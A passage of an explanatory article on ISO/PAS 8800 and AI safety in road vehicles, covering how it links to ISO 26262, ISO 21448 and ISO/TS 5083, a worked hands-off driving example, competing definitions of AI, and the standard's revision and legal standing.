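| What to do after retraining | Validate and approve the new version | The team chooses which tests to repeat | The team decides which regressions it can accept |

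Guidance on training data has improved most since 2019. Under ISO/PAS 8800, an assessor can ask for the data requirements, the analysis of the data set and the approval of the latest version, so the machine-learning department can no longer keep its data work to itself. Several annexes offer help with methods, including an example argument, a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and a list of typical performance metrics. All eight annexes are informative, so a team can choose other methods.

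The developer still has to fill in the last column. ISO devotes about a page to metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds, and another to the role of numerical targets. A page is enough to explain how to think about a threshold, but not to set one for every detector.

### Who converts the vehicle's risk into a miss rate?

In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO assumes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates and other measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that those two older standards do not make this possible for Level 3 systems.

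Dividing the work this way makes sense because the supplier of a detector does not know how hard the car brakes or how fast it will drive, so the supplier cannot decide alone how many misses are safe. A second hazard analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 might also have contradicted the first.

But the division leaves a gap between the vehicle's acceptance criterion and the requirements for the AI system. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) write in *What's Really Different with AI?* that ISO demands traceability between the two but gives no specific guidance on how to achieve it. ISCaP is one candidate for closing this gap.

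### A function with a harmless rating

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm want developers to apply ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 together. They worry about components rated QM, for "quality management". A component gets this rating when its risk, as assessed under ISO 26262, is too low for any ASIL, but some engineers take it to mean that the component cannot be dangerous.

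The worked example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software has to recognise whether the car is on a motorway. If a similar road runs beside the motorway, the software may misjudge which road the car is on and offer hands-off driving on the wrong one. If the driver accepts, the car could compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit something.

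ISO 26262 rates a hazard by severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Here the ratings are:

- **S2:** severe injuries that people will probably survive
- **E2:** a low probability of being in the situation
- **C2:** drivers can normally prevent the harm

Together these give QM. If the situation were common enough to be rated E4, the same hazard would be ASIL B. The SOTIF assessment leaves exposure out at this stage. Since both severity and controllability are above zero, the developer has to examine the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion.

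This is a sound argument against skipping the SOTIF analysis, and it doesn't depend on AI. Hand-written software that matched the car's position to a map could make the same mistake. AI matters for the next step, in which Abbaspour and colleagues use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine requirements for the learned software. These include:

- using GPS, camera and radar together
- losing less than 1 percent accuracy when GPS is off by 5 metres
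- classifying at least 99 percent of situations correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours
- alerting the driver and slowing down within 100 milliseconds if confidence falls below 0.80

They present the list as a proof of concept, and its numbers need more work. The software calculates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, an accuracy of 99 percent allows 1,800 errors in that time, but the other half of the same requirement allows only one.

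The stricter half still doesn't show that the car is safe. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so to meet the target, no more than one in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event. They plan to measure the remaining risk in tests and tighten the requirements if it is too high, for example by raising the confidence threshold to 0.85. They report no such tests and assume the initial risk exceeds the criterion.

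The threshold also protects poorly against the original hazard. If an overconfident network outputs a confidence of 0.95 for the road beside the motorway, neither threshold triggers an alarm.

### What counts as AI

Before applying ISO/PAS 8800, a developer must decide whether a component counts as AI. Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, found that official definitions of AI conflict.

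The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. ISO/IEC 22989, a general standard on AI terms, covers engineered systems that generate such outputs for objectives set by people. Nolte and colleagues consider both definitions broad enough to include ordinary rule-based software. For example, a hand-written program that brakes when radar data indicate a collision within two seconds makes a decision for an objective set by people.

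ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model more narrowly, as one that produces an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This covers the pedestrian detector but not the braking rule. Nolte and colleagues prefer this definition, but it also leaves the boundary unclear. They count old-fashioned expert systems as AI and fixed sets of rules as ordinary software, although people write the knowledge in both.

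They also think engineers blame AI for difficulties that come from the open world. In their hypothetical example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. The car does not slow down because the developers never specified that hidden areas can contain people.

A better network would not solve this. With the braking figures from the ISCaP example, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 7.5 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time, even if both detect the person in the first image.

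Nolte and colleagues therefore want a single analysis of how the vehicle should behave, made before anyone decides which parts to train and used for all three standards. Under ISO 26262, engineers ask which faults could cause the car to pass too fast. Under ISO 21448, they identify the missing specification. If they use a learned component, ISO/PAS 8800 adds a data requirement, such as labelled hidden areas in the training images. The analyses could share a starting point in this way, but Nolte and colleagues say that engineers still lack a complete method for connecting them.

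ISO/PAS 8800's life cycles for the AI system and its data overlap with other standards. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists separate general standards for the life cycle of AI systems (ISO/IEC 5338), the life cycle of data (ISO/IEC 8183) and data quality (the ISO/IEC 5259 series). A company that assigns each document to a different department could end up with several plans for the same images.

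### Where ISO/TS 5083 fits

ISO/TS 5083:2025 is a technical specification for automated driving systems, which drive without a person watching the road. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 lists it among the documents a developer can use for the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the learned components of automated driving systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the annex's draft title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems".

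A robotaxi developer could therefore use ISO/TS 5083 for the driving system as a whole and ISO/PAS 8800 for its pedestrian detector. An automatic emergency brake in a human-driven car is not an automated driving system, so its developer would mainly work with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

### Revisions and legal force

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. ISO had abandoned two preliminary projects for a specification in parts, and has since registered an early-stage project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts. The current text reaches ISO's six-year limit for such specifications at the end of 2030.

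Engineers who want worked examples may get them sooner from a technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Its project entry at DIN, the German standards body, gives 2 June 2026 as the start of the work. The ISO working group on safety and artificial intelligence is responsible for the report. A technical report cannot set requirements, but it could show how a team derives a numerical target for its detector from a vehicle hazard.

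ISO's documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Nolte and colleagues point out that product-compliance laws typically require manufacturers to follow the state of the art, which may include research, standards and good industry practice. A manufacturer that ignores ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800 may therefore have to justify that decision, even if no law names either document.

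Regulators can also require the kind of evidence SOTIF calls for without requiring compliance with the standard. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a manufacturer seeking approval for such a system must show the approval authority that it is free of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, such as missed detections, as well as from faults.
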